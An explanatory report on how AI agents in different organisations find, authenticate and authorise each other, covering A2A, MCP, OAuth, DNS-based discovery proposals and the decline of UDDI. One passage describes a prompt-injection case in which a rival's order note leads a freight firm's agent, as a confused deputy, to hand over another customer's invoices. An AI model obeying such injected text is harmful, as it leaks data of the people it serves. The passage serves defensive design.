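# Finding AI agents across organisations and limiting what they may do

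## What has to happen before one organisation's agent can use another's?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. A program that reads a factory's stock levels, works out that steel will run short and places an order is an agent, but a chatbot that only returns text is not. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online sign-in, likewise distinguishes agents, which act on decisions their model makes while running, from conventional software, which follows rules a programmer wrote beforehand. Some tasks that companies give to agents need a service from another company, which may run its own agent to handle such requests.

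Suppose Alder, a manufacturer, runs a purchasing agent that has to book a shipment for at most €2,000. Birch, a freight firm, runs a booking agent that could take the order. Birch doesn't do customs paperwork, so its agent passes that part to an agent run by Cedar, a customs broker. Alder is the purchasing agent's principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The purchasing agent is the client agent, the one that looks for help, and Birch's is the provider agent, the one that offers it. Birch's agent is also a client agent when it deals with Cedar's. Each firm has its own trust domain, the set of systems whose identities and rules it administers. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "security domain" for the same idea. Alder's administrator can create and delete accounts at Alder but not at Birch.

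For the shipment to go through safely, Alder's agent must locate Birch's agent, read its description and verify who published it. The two sides must establish each other's identity, and someone must grant permission. Birch's agent must then delegate the customs work, and someone must be able to revoke the permissions when the job ends or goes wrong.

These seven steps can come in a different order. Akhavain, Moussa and King (2026) describe a scheme in which an agent registers, proves who it is and receives authorisation before anyone can discover it. Their paper, *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)*, is a work in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. That order suits a system with somebody in charge of registration. Nobody handles registration for both Alder and Birch,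 so Alder's agent searches first.

### Locating an agent and reading its description

The first step is discovery, which means learning that an agent exists, where to reach it and what its provider says it offers. A directory is a service that answers discovery queries. Alder may already know Birch by name and need only the address, or it may know only that it needs a carrier to Oslo, which is a much harder query. Without discovery, an employee has to type in each partner's address by hand, which is tolerable for five partners. Akhavain and colleagues describe a case close to Alder's, in which a customer-service agent needs a logistics-tracking agent in another organisation. They observe that today's platform-specific mechanisms do not interoperate, so agents cannot be found from outside their own platform.

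When the client does know the name, the Domain Name System (DNS) can supply the address. DNS is the internet's distributed lookup service for names such as birch.example. To reach Birch, a computer queries a server called a resolver, which works through the name from right to left. A root server refers the resolver to the server for .example, which refers it to the server Birch has chosen, which returns the record. A record may hold the numerical address of a web server or a short piece of text, and Birch can change its own records at any time. In *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026), Agent Community argues that agents should try DNS first because it already exists everywhere and each operator controls its own part. Agent Community maintains one of the competing proposals for using DNS this way, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also acknowledges that control of a domain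 name does not by itself prove legal authority, delegated permission or safe behaviour.

Once the client agent has the provider agent's address, it has to find out what the provider agent does and how to communicate with it. Otherwise, it may offer a load of solvents to a firm that carries no dangerous goods, or send a request in a format the provider agent rejects. Two protocols (agreed formats and rules for exchanging messages) matter most here.

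Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing work from one agent to another. It starts with the agent card, a machine-readable file in which a provider describes what its agent can do, where to reach it and how a client must authenticate. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists the other objects in the protocol: tasks, which have an identifier and pass through states such as "working" or "completed"; messages, which carry text, files or structured data; and artifacts, which are the results of a task. The client sees only these objects, so Birch's model, tools and internal plan stay hidden, and Alder's agent can follow its booking only through the states that Birch's agent reports. A client that leaves out the version header is treated as a version 0.3 client, and an agent that supports only version 1.0 returns an error. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two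 months later. Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and its home page compares it to a USB-C port. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, which opens a separate client connection to each server, and each server exposes a tool or source of data, such as a stock database. The host keeps the full conversation, passes each server only the context it needs, and enforces consent and security rules. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, four times the level at the start of the year. In the example, Alder's agent might read Alder's stock figures over MCP and place the order with Birch over A2A. The boundary between MCP and A2A is loose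 in practice, since an MCP server can have another agent behind it.

### Verifying the publisher and establishing identity

Anyone can write a file that describes a booking agent and put Birch's name on it, so the third step is to check whether Birch published the description. If Alder's agent skips this check, an impostor can copy Birch's card, change the address, and receive the list of goods, the collection point and perhaps the payment. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both A2A and MCP, calls an unsigned agent card, which carries no proof of origin, "a suggestion". Akhavain and colleagues distinguish between checking that the source of a listing is authoritative and checking that the listed agent is what it claims to be.

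The proof is usually a digital signature. Birch generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Software uses the private key to compute a signature over the file, and anyone with the public key can check that signature against the file. The check fails if even one character has changed. The client also needs a way to know that the public key belongs to Birch, which is the purpose of a certificate. A certificate is a short document in which a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and operating systems already trust, binds an identifier such as birch.example to a public key and signs the result. Web browsers check a server's certificate each time they open an encrypted connection using Transport Layer Security (TLS). A signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that its contents are true. A fraudster who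 registers birch-freight.example can also get a valid certificate for that name.

A genuine card doesn't identify the caller to Birch. The fourth step is therefore authentication, in which each side establishes who the other is. Alder's agent normally uses TLS to check that it has reached the server named in the certificate. In the other direction, South says a service must authenticate both the agent software and the user who has delegated something to it. Birch needs to know that the caller is Alder's purchasing agent and that it is acting with Alder's authority. Otherwise Birch cannot tell a customer from a competitor trying to find out its rates, and it doesn't know whom to invoice.

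Some organisations get around this step by giving the agent an employee's password or an API key, a fixed string that a service accepts in place of a login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, calls sharing credentials with agents a common pattern and objects to it on two grounds. If the agent uses an employee's password, Birch's records name the employee even when the agent acted, so nobody can later tell which of them did what. An API key doesn't prove who is using it, because anyone who copies it from a configuration file or a log can use it too. NIST says agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them.

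### Granting, delegating and revoking permission

The fifth step is authorisation, which means deciding what the authenticated party may do. People often confuse it with authentication because the words sound alike. Authorisation is made up of permissions, which are rules that each allow a named operation on a named resource, such as "create a booking on Alder's account". Administrators usually bundle permissions into roles, such as "shipping clerk", and assign the roles to users or agents. If Birch authenticates Alder's agent but skips authorisation, the agent can do whatever the account can do, including cancelling last week's shipments or changing their delivery addresses.

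The example needs two grants, one from each organisation. Birch decides whether Alder's agent may create bookings in Birch's system. Alder decides whether its agent may commit Alder's money, and up to what sum. Birch cannot see Alder's budget rules, so it can enforce the €2,000 ceiling only if the request includes it in a form that Birch's systems check. If the ceiling is written only in the agent's instructions, it holds only as long as the model follows them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority for a task under stated conditions, from an approval, which explicitly confirms one sensitive operation or an extension to the grant. Alder might grant bookings up to €2,000 and require a manager's approval above that.

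A token usually carries permissions. It is a credential, usually short-lived, that a service checks before acting. The token's scope is the label or structured limit that specifies those permissions. The usual standard for issuing tokens is OAuth, which lets a service allow third-party software to act for a user without the user's password. For example, when a travel app needs to read someone's calendar, it sends the user to the calendar company's authorisation server, where the user logs in and sees what the app is requesting. If the user agrees, the server sends the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for a token with the scope "read calendar". The app attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the operation. The user can cancel the app's access without changing the password. MCP uses OAuth for authorisation,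 so agents can now get access in the same way. OAuth suits agents less well, partly because the user in this example approves a known list of operations, whereas an agent may decide on its operations only after the user has granted access.

The sixth step begins when Birch's agent turns to Cedar. Delegation means passing part of one's permissions to another party. Cedar's agent needs the invoice for the goods and permission to file one declaration, but not permission to rebook the truck. Attenuation narrows permissions at each delegation so that none can grow. Without it, the easy course for Birch's agent is to forward its own token, which gives Cedar every permission Birch held. Zhou and Zhang stress that holding a permission at one point does not establish permission at the next. For example, Birch may be allowed to read Alder's invoice without being allowed to send it to Cedar. If Cedar's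 agent simply presents itself as Alder, the customs office has no record of the two parties in between. South calls this impersonation and contrasts it with true delegation, in which the token names both the user and the agent acting for that user.

An agent with wide permissions can do damage even if nobody steals its credentials. Suppose Birch's agent can read every customer's shipping file, and a rival of Alder places a small order with a line in the notes field asking for Alder's last five invoices "for comparison". If the agent obeys, the rival has succeeded with prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent has also acted as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions on behalf of a party that lacks them. This can happen even though Birch authenticated the rival correctly and its agent was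 allowed to open Alder's file.

The last requirement is a way to revoke a permission or credential, which means withdrawing it before it expires. If Alder cancels the order or finds that its agent has been behaving strangely, it needs to know how to end the permission for everyone who holds part of it. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting the token until that date. Delegation makes revocation harder because Cedar's agent may keep working after Alder has changed its plan, and South finds no clear, immediate way to carry a revocation down a chain of tokens that agents have passed on without contacting the issuer. Revoking a credential also doesn't remove the agent's identity, and South warns that a compromised agent that is still registered remains a dormant threat.

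### Why an address is not a permission

The first three steps and the last four solve different problems. Knowing the address of Birch's agent gives Alder no right to book anything. A2A deployments keep finding an agent separate from using it. According to Ghumare, the card is public while the endpoint that accepts tasks requires authentication, and putting both behind the same login is a beginner's mistake, because a new client cannot discover a card that it needs a token to fetch. Even within a single company's systems, Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* requires one permission to look an agent up and another to call it. Zhou and Zhang describe the general distinction in terms of tools, separating those available for an agent to invoke from those it is authorised to invoke.

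Discovery nonetheless affects security, because the listing influences who gets the work. Ghumare notes that a routing agent reads the skills section of a card to decide whether to send a task, and advises providers to write the examples there more like product copy than documentation. Alder's agent, comparing two carriers, may pick the one with the better-written card. It then sends a request containing the goods, the route and the dates, and perhaps the most that Alder will pay. Birch's access controls don't protect Alder from this, because they protect Birch and run only after Alder's agent has chosen where to send its data. South observes that at a first meeting the service has no earlier relationship with the agent, and the agent's user has no basis for trusting the service. South suggests that the agent pause and ask its user on a separate, trusted device before it shares any data,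 which is sensible for a first contact but would become tiresome if repeated many times.

### What a single organisation has and two organisations lack

Inside Alder most of this is routine. One administrator keeps the list of approved agents, one identity provider (the system that holds accounts and logs people in) authenticates them, and one set of rules covers the roles. If an agent misbehaves, the same administrator switches it off. Anthropic describes a version of this for MCP in which an administrator authorises a connection to a tool once, and employees inherit access through their existing groups in the company's identity provider. South judges that existing OAuth methods work well for agents that use several tools inside one trust domain while the user is present, but that significant gaps appear once agents cross into another domain.

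Alder and Birch have no common administrator. Alder's role "purchaser" has no meaning in Birch's systems, and an order to disable an agent takes effect only inside the company that issues it. The companies lack what NIST calls a *trust relationship*, meaning policies on how parties in different domains honour each other's authorisations. Federation, in which one trust domain accepts identities that another vouches for, partly solves this problem for people, but there is no settled equivalent for agents yet.

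Public bodies working on agent identity have mostly begun with work that doesn't yet let one organisation's agent use another's. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) plans a NIST project on agents inside enterprises, where an organisation keeps more control, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase. At the IETF, King and Farrel (2026), in *Requirements for the Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN)*, were still setting out in October 2026 what a shared way of discovering agents across organisations would have to do. Farrel (2026), in *DAWN Terminology*, separates the discovery lookup from searching, reading further information and negotiating capabilities, and only the lookup is in scope. A finished standard would give Alder's agent an address and a few basic facts about Birch's,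 but the two companies would still have to arrange the permissions themselves.

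## What did earlier directories of services and software agents show?

Engineers have built directories for use across many organisations since the 1980s. The closest precedent for what Alder needs is UDDI, a public directory of web services that opened in 2000. Its main operators closed it in 2006, when most of its listings had been dead for years. Some directories inside companies have lasted much longer.

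### Trees of names: X.500 and LDAP

X.500 is a family of standards from 1988 for a single worldwide directory of people, organisations and machines. Its entries form a tree, with countries near the top, organisations below them, then departments, then people or devices. Birch would run the server for its own branch, and only Birch's administrators could decide who may write there. If Alder's software asked its local server about an entry at Birch, that server would either forward the question to Birch's server or reply with the address of the server to ask.

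X.500 relied on a bulky set of network protocols that ran poorly on small computers. In 1993 engineers published the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP), which works over ordinary internet connections. An LDAP client logs in, names a branch of the directory tree and sends a filter such as "department = purchasing". The server returns the matching entries that the client is allowed to see.

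The worldwide tree never came into general use, but organisations did adopt LDAP internally. Microsoft's Active Directory, which many companies use to manage staff accounts and computers, answers LDAP queries. People notice mistakes in such a directory quickly, because an employee whose entry is wrong may be unable to log in and will call the help desk.

### Finding services by type: DNS service discovery

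DNS service discovery uses ordinary DNS records to find services of a given type under a given domain. To find a printer, a laptop queries the domain for all services of the type "printing" and receives a list of printer names. It then queries one of those names and receives the printer's address, along with a short text record that may indicate whether it prints in colour. On a local network each printer announces itself, so an unplugged printer soon disappears from the list. Birch's administrators would write the records under birch.example.

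DNS service discovery is common in offices and homes, where the type of device is obvious and the network is small. Once Alder knows Birch's name, Alder could use the method to list Birch's booking services, but not to find out who carries solvents to Oslo. *Agent Directory* (Jimenez, 2026), a proposal at the IETF, lets software use DNS service discovery to find a directory on the local network. The directory then handles searches by capability, because DNS cannot carry the descriptions efficiently.

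### Yellow pages and matchmakers for software agents

In the 1990s, researchers built programs they called software agents, which exchanged structured messages and mostly followed rules that programmers had written. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, wrote standards for them. The standards required every agent platform to include a Directory Facilitator, a "yellow pages" service where agents registered descriptions of their services and could later change or delete them. A search started in the local facilitator and could continue into others that had registered with it, so several platforms could share their listings.

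FIPA (2001) calls the facilitator a "trusted, benign custodian" of the directory, but says the facilitator cannot guarantee the accuracy of what agents register. Registering doesn't commit an agent to anything, and the agent may refuse a request for a service it advertises. The design was used mostly in research. JADE, a toolkit for building such agents, includes a standard facilitator. *Service Composition in Open Agent Societies* (2003) describes Agentcities, a network of FIPA platforms that researchers set up to demonstrate what agents could do.

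Yellow pages work well only if both sides use the same categories. In *Larks*, Sycara, Widoff and colleagues (2002) tried to match requests to advertisements by content. Both have the same fields: the subject area, the inputs, the outputs, the conditions on each, the meanings of the words used, and a plain description. Birch might advertise that it takes a weight and two addresses, returns a booking, and accepts nothing over 20 tonnes.

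A program called a matchmaker compares a request with the stored advertisements using up to five filters:

- Context matching discards advertisements from unrelated subject areas.
- Profile comparison measures how much distinctive vocabulary the two texts share.
- Similarity matching compares the meanings of their individual parts.
- Signature matching checks that the types of input and output fit.
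- Constraint matching checks that the conditions are logically compatible.

Using fewer filters is faster but gives less precise matches. The matchmaker returns a ranked list of providers, and the requesting agent contacts one directly. A broker instead forwards the request and returns the result, which saves the requester some messages but sends all the traffic through one point.

Vocabulary was the hard part. If Alder and Birch both write "container" without attaching a definition, the matchmaker treats the word as having the same meaning, even if one firm means a steel shipping box and the other a plastic drum. Today's language models handle this much better because they can compare ordinary prose. But all five filters compare only descriptions, and none tests whether Birch can deliver what it advertises.

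### UDDI, the open directory

A web service is a program that other programs call over the web, for example to get a freight quote. Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI) was a standard for directories of such services. IBM, Microsoft, SAP and NTT Communications ran a public directory called the UDDI Business Registry. Under the *UDDI Version 2.04 API Specification*, anyone could publish or search for free. Each operator ran a node, and the nodes copied new entries to one another within 24 hours.

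A registry entry gave the company's name and contacts, the categories its services belonged to, and technical details. A developer searched by keyword or category, opened a promising entry and followed a link to a file written in the Web Services Description Language (WSDL). The file listed the operations the service offered and the data each one needed. The developer then wrote a program to call them. The registry held only the link, so an entry could remain after its file had disappeared.

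This was common. Kim and Rosu, in *A Survey of Public Web Services* (2004), checked the registry weekly from August 2003 to January 2004. It listed about 1,200 services, and for roughly 67% of them no description file could be retrieved. They sent each remaining service a deliberately invalid message and counted it as working if it returned a proper error. About 16% of these remaining services were down, which leaves about 330 that responded, or 28% of those listed. Over the six months, the number of registrations rose slightly while the number with a retrievable file fell.

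In their longer report on the first three months, Kim and Rosu (2003) add that very few organisations updated their files after publishing them. The largest host of services was a site of programming examples, and the count dipped in October when a server for a Microsoft programming contest, which hosted 54 services, went offline.

### Why did the public directory decay?

The operators explained in *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, published through OASIS, the standards consortium responsible for UDDI, that the registry's main purpose had been to prove that the specifications worked. They considered that goal met, with more than 50,000 entries copied between nodes. That figure presumably includes company records and other data as well as services. The closure in January 2006 is therefore weak evidence of failure on its own. The dead listings are better evidence, because Kim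 and Rosu found them more than two years earlier, while the operators were still promoting the registry.

Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a post on one of the company's blogs, compares the registry to a tragedy of the commons, in which everybody uses a shared resource and nobody pays for its upkeep. Anyone could publish, but nobody checked quality or removed old entries, and nobody directly funded that work. The post combines two problems that call for different remedies, a lack of checks on new entries and a lack of incentive to maintain old ones.

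Search engines also list description files that anyone can put on the web, without checking whether the services behind them are any good. In October 2007, Al-Masri and Mahmoud collected 1,405 links from UDDI registries that were still open and 3,672 from search engines (*Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web*). Only 47% of the registry links worked, compared with 92% of the search engine links. After they discarded files that were not proper service descriptions, 17% of the registry links and 80% of the search engine links remained. They attribute much of the gap to search engines revisiting pages and dropping dead links, which the registries had no routine for doing.

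The comparison isn't entirely fair to the registries, since many of their entries were tests from the start. A valid file also doesn't prove that the service works. In *Web Service Discovery*, Hagemann, Letz and Vossen (2007) tried the first ten results of a Google search for description files and could call only one service. Still, rechecking entries seems to have mattered more than screening them on submission, and it takes little effort. In Jimenez's proposal, an entry expires after 24 hours by default unless the agent renews it. This would remove the entries of abandoned agents, but a running agent could keep renewing an incorrect description.

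Better upkeep would not have saved the public registry if few people wanted to search it. Hagemann and colleagues compared the commercial and volunteer catalogues of web services in May 2007 with a survey from the end of 2005. StrikeIron, a marketplace that monitored its listed services and handled billing, had the checks and the incentive that the public registry lacked, but its list still shrank from about 1,000 services to about 70. XMethods, an open catalogue, fell from 3,124 to about 500. Some of the earlier counts were estimates, but errors in them could not explain declines this large.

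Hagemann and colleagues also found that many listed services did trivial jobs such as converting units. People learned of the services they did want, such as Amazon's, through the provider's name and needed no central directory. In one automated use of the public registry, Microsoft's server software looked up the addresses of Microsoft's own activation services rather than those of an unfamiliar provider.

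A few catalogues grew, and ProgrammableWeb grew by far the most, from 86 listings to 429. It showed working applications built on each service, along with ratings and comments from other developers. So there was some demand for outside services, but developers seem to have wanted evidence that a service had worked for somebody else. Weak demand for a plain list of services is the best explanation of why nobody paid to maintain the public registry, and the lack of maintenance explains its dead entries. The evidence for weak demand is indirect, because outsiders could count the registry's entries but not its queries.

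A directory inside a company gets users and upkeep almost automatically. Staff need it to do their jobs, and an administrator is paid to correct it and can delete an entry without asking another firm. LDAP is good evidence for this, but UDDI's record inside companies is less clear. Tilkov (2004), in *Is UDDI a failure?*, conceded that the public registry had failed but defended UDDI for use within a company or a group of trusted partners. *Enterprises Not Ready for UDDI* (2002), an article in MCPmag, a trade magazine unconnected with the MCP protocol, reported slow uptake inside companies too. The public registry's operators wrote of broad deployment when they closed it, but they were selling UDDI products. Hagemann and colleagues examined only public catalogues and drew no conclusion about private ones.

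A directory for a single industry would fall between the two extremes and might suit Alder and Birch. Hagemann and colleagues describe one with an administrator, rules for entries and perhaps a membership fee. A freight association could run it, and its members would have a reason to report dead listings. Hagemann and colleagues found no example among the public catalogues, so the design is plausible but has no track record.

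### What these designs took for granted

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) argues that older systems assume fixed network addresses and trust based on who owns a system. The criticism fits UDDI, whose entries went out of date whenever a provider moved a file. It applies less well to DNS service discovery, where printers join and leave the network throughout the day, or to the work of Sycara and colleagues, who expected agents to appear and disappear unpredictably.

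A more widespread assumption was that a service's behaviour stays the same until a programmer changes it. All these directories describe a service by its name, its location, or its inputs and outputs, which is usually enough for a conventional freight-quote program. But Birch can give its booking agent a new model or new instructions without changing its listing. The agent may then handle the same request differently, and daily checks of its address would not detect the change.

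UDDI also depended in practice on a human developer, who read the documentation, tried the service, perhaps signed a contract, and wrote the chosen provider into the program. Hagemann and colleagues judged it unrealistic for a program to find and call an unfamiliar provider while running, because the program would not know what data to send, nobody could test the combination in advance, and there would be no agreement with the provider about the quality of service. FIPA and Sycara's group did design for software that chose its own providers, but their agents needed formal descriptions that programmers had prepared.

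AI models can read a description and compose a suitable request, so not knowing what data to send is largely no longer an obstacle. The other two objections still apply to Alder's agent, which may choose Birch within seconds based on a listing that Birch wrote, without a trial booking or a contract.

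## How can an agent be located across organisations today?

Alder's agent may start its search with the exact name of Birch's booking agent, with only Birch's domain, birch.example, or with only the need for a carrier to Oslo. According to *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026), each of these starting points takes more time and computing power than the one before. Existing designs handle the third least well. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 designs and finds none that suits every situation, from a set of tools bundled with an application to an unrestricted search of the internet.

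### A card at a fixed web address

The simplest design puts a file at a standard path on the provider's own web server. A provider that follows A2A serves its agent card at /.well-known/agent-card.json. By convention, /.well-known/ holds files that software looks for in the same place on every site. Alder's agent gets the address of birch.example from DNS, requests the card's path and receives the card.

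In A2A version 1.0, the card contains:

- the agent's name, description and version
- one or more addresses, each with the protocol version it accepts
- optional features, such as sending partial results while a task is running
- the data formats the agent accepts and returns
- the ways a client can log in
- a list of skills, each with an identifier, a description, tags and sample requests

Birch's card might list a skill called "book-freight", with the tag "dangerous goods" and the sample request "Collect two pallets in Hamburg and deliver them to Oslo by Friday". If the skill fits its task, Alder's agent picks an address with a protocol version it supports, obtains the credential the card requires and sends the task.

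A single fixed path suits a domain with one agent. If Birch also runs an agent for invoices, it can publish a second file at /.well-known/api-catalog that links to each agent's card. For this, A2A uses a file defined by a 2025 internet standard for listing a site's programming interfaces.

Birch writes its own card, needs nobody's approval and can correct a mistake within minutes. No directory operator learns that Alder looked at the card. But Alder has to know Birch's domain first. *Zero-Configuration Agent Discovery* (Jakab and Brockners, 2026) proposes removing this requirement on local networks by letting agents announce themselves, much as printers do. That would help Alder find an agent in its own warehouse but not one at Birch.

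A card also can't notify earlier visitors of a change. If Birch stops carrying solvents on Monday, Alder's agent won't have this information until it downloads the card again. Despite these limits, Jimenez and colleagues find that publishing a self-description at a fixed place is the most widely deployed pattern. Basic MCP offers even less help with finding servers, since somebody has to give the client each server's address in advance.

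### DNS-AID and its rival from Verisign

DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID) moves the first step of finding an agent from the web server into DNS. Infoblox, which sells DNS products, developed the initial code. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* reports that the Linux Foundation now hosts the project and that Cloudflare and GoDaddy are among its first members.

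The design uses an existing type of DNS record called SVCB, short for "service binding", which can hold connection details as well as a name. Suppose Alder already has the name booking.birch.example. Its agent asks DNS for the SVCB record at that name, and the answer can contain:

- the host that runs the agent, which may belong to a hosting company rather than to Birch
- the host's numerical addresses and port
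- the protocol the agent uses, such as A2A or MCP
- the path of the agent card
- the location of a description of the agent's capabilities, with a hash of that description

A hash is a short value that software computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different value. Alder's agent downloads the description, computes the hash itself and must reject the description if the two values differ. An optional second query returns details of the certificate that Birch's server should present. Alder's agent then connects directly to Birch's agent.

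If Alder knows only birch.example, its agent queries the name _index._agents.birch.example. The record there points to a server with a list of the agents Birch has chosen to advertise. Alder's agent downloads the list, uses its model to select the entry that best fits a shipment to Oslo, and looks up that entry's SVCB record. The agent can save the entry's name and skip the list next time. Mozley and colleagues do not specify the list's format, so software that can read Birch's list may fail on Cedar's.

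DNS-AID alone can't help Alder if it knows only that it needs a carrier. Mozley and colleagues exclude search by capability from their May 2026 draft, but suggest that someone could build a search service by collecting many organisations' lists. Help Net Security, however, lists search by capability as one of DNS-AID's three methods. It also gives a longer name pattern, such as _chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com, whereas Mozley and colleagues prefer a plain name like the one Alder used. The project's software and the draft seem to have diverged, and a client that tries only one pattern could miss a provider that uses the other.

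DNS resolvers keep copies of the answers they receive for a period that the provider sets, which is an hour in the draft's examples. If Birch moves its agent, some clients may go to the old address for up to an hour. The copies also let clients find Birch until they expire, even if its DNS server fails.

Alder's DNS queries reveal something about its business. The resolver's operator and anyone watching unencrypted DNS traffic can see that Alder asked for Birch's booking agent. Mozley and colleagues recommend encrypting the queries, which hides them from onlookers but not from the resolver's operator.

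Verisign, which runs the central database of .com names, instead proposes two new types of DNS record, AIDISCA and AIINDEX (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026, *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)*). An AIDISCA record holds an agent's protocol, a short list of its capabilities, its address and its certificate details. An AIINDEX record lists the names of the agents that a domain advertises, so Alder's agent would get Birch's list from DNS rather than from a separate server.

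They argue for a single record because a client that gathers facts from several places takes longer and may get only some of them. They also require DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures on DNS records, and tell clients to discard any record that fails the check. DNS-AID recommends DNSSEC but can run without it.

New record types are harder to deploy because the tools that administrators use to edit DNS have to support them. Mozley and colleagues already describe a fallback to plain text records for tools that lack SVCB, which has been a standard since 2023. Even fewer tools would probably support Verisign's types. The IETF's *Document Search* shows two intellectual-property disclosures for Verisign's draft and none for the other 16 discovery drafts it lists. Such disclosures alert implementers to patents or patent applications that may cover a design.

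Jimenez and colleagues examined four other DNS proposals, including DNS-AID. All four use DNS for names and locations, but they differ in the type of record, the pattern for names, and how much detail they put in DNS rather than in a file. A draft that appeared on 27 October 2026, *Common Agent DNS Discovery Parameters*, seems from its title to be an attempt to settle some of these differences. IETF drafts expire after six months unless renewed. The May version of DNS-AID reached its expiry date on 28 November 2026, and Verisign's draft is due to expire on 7 December.

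### Agentic Resource Discovery

Birch could publish a flawless card and DNS records and still get no orders from firms that have never heard of it. *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*, on dri.es, describes the same problem for a website. The site's owner had published a catalogue of its search functions, but an agent that doesn't know the site exists has no reason to look for the catalogue and will probably search Google instead.

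Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is an attempt to build the equivalent of web search for finding agents and tools. The group behind it includes Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Hugging Face, Cisco, Nvidia and Salesforce. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) describes how version 0.5, from May, worked.

Birch first publishes a file called ai-catalog.json on its domain, again under /.well-known/. Each entry has an identifier that includes the domain, such as urn:ai:birch.example:freight:booking. It also has a name, a type and either a link to the agent card or the card itself. Clients use the type to distinguish A2A agents, MCP servers and anything else listed, so one file can cover them all. Birch may add a description, tags and two to five sample requests.

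A search service then collects the file. It can try the fixed path, or follow a pointer that Birch has placed in a web page, in DNS or in robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to web crawlers. Every ARD search service must be able to crawl the web for entries in this way. The service may convert the sample requests into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so a request for "haulage" can match an entry that mentions only "freight".

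Alder's agent now sends the search service a request such as "carrier for 600 kg of solvents from Hamburg to Oslo". It can add filters, for example to see only A2A agents or only entries that claim a particular security audit. The service returns a ranked list, ten entries at a time by default, and gives each a relevance score from 0 to 100. Bu and colleagues forbid clients to treat this score as a rating of trust or safety, which an agent would be doing if it simply hired the top result.

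A search service doesn't have to list every provider. Its reply can include referrals, which are the addresses of other search services that may list more. A general service might refer Alder's agent to a freight association's service, where the agent would repeat its request. Alternatively, a service can query others itself and merge the results. AGNTCY, an open-source project with its own directory, comments that doing this takes one line in the specification but is a distributed-systems problem in practice.

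The main advantage of an ARD service is that it scales. Bu and colleagues observe that most language models choose tools by reading every available description, which becomes impossible with thousands or millions of agents. An ARD service filters the agents first and gives the model a short list.

They also write that new entries become discoverable as soon as their publishers post them, but this is true only if a crawler visits at that moment. The studies of web service listings suggest that regular revisiting will matter a great deal. An ARD service that crawls once a month would send Alder to agents that no longer exist.

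The search operator also learns much more than a DNS resolver. Alder's request reveals the goods, the weight and the route to the operator, and to any other operators the service passes it to. Alder can limit this by searching for "carrier to Oslo, dangerous goods" and sending the weight, dates and price ceiling only to the carriers it shortlists. Providers also have an incentive to write their sample requests as advertising, as they do with agent cards.

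ARD is still changing. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) reached version 0.91 on 26 August. Entries can now use terms from outside vocabularies, in a format called JSON-LD that links each term to a published definition. A freight association could define "dangerous goods class" once, and any search service that recognised the term could filter by it. Older entries remain valid. API Evangelist, a site that tracks interface standards, gives identifiers that begin with urn:air, where version 0.5 used urn:ai. This small change could break software that checks the prefix.

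There may not be much to search yet. One crawl, which the next section examines, found only 310 valid agent cards.

### The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service

ARD lets anyone run a search service, but each service still depends on its operator. In the AGNTCY project's design, many servers hold parts of one directory. *Agent Directory Service*, by Muscariello and Polic of Cisco (2026), describes how this directory finds a record without a central index.

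Birch writes a record describing its agent and labels the record with skills and industries from fixed lists. The skills form a tree with 15 main categories and more than 100 specific skills. Software computes a hash of the record to use as its identifier. Alder's agent can accept a copy from any server, even one it doesn't trust, because it can recompute the hash and detect any alteration.

The directory's servers find records with Kademlia, a type of distributed hash table, which stores pairs of keys and values across many machines. Kademlia gives every server and key a number from the same range, and stores each pair on the servers whose numbers are closest to the key's. The distance between two numbers *a* and *b* is *a* XOR *b*, which means writing both in binary, putting a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, and reading the result as a number.

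To look up a key, a server queries the servers it knows that are closest to the key. They return servers that are closer, and the search continues until it finds none closer. Each round typically removes at least half the remaining distance, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of servers. A network of a million servers would need about 20 rounds or fewer, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

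Alder's search needs two lookups. The first finds the identifiers of all records that carry a given label. Alder's agent might look up the label for transport and logistics and the label for a skill it needs, and keep only the identifiers that appear in both lists. The second finds the servers that store the record for each remaining identifier. The agent downloads the record from one of them and checks its hash. Keeping the two mappings separate lets servers copy or move a record without changing the lists of identifiers under each label.

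The labels don't serve a buyer like Alder well. Muscariello and Polic's example skills are mostly technical abilities of AI systems, such as sentiment analysis and object detection, and the industries are broad. A "transport" label would narrow the search, but Alder's agent would still have to read each record to learn who carries solvents to Oslo. ARD's free-text search suits that question better.

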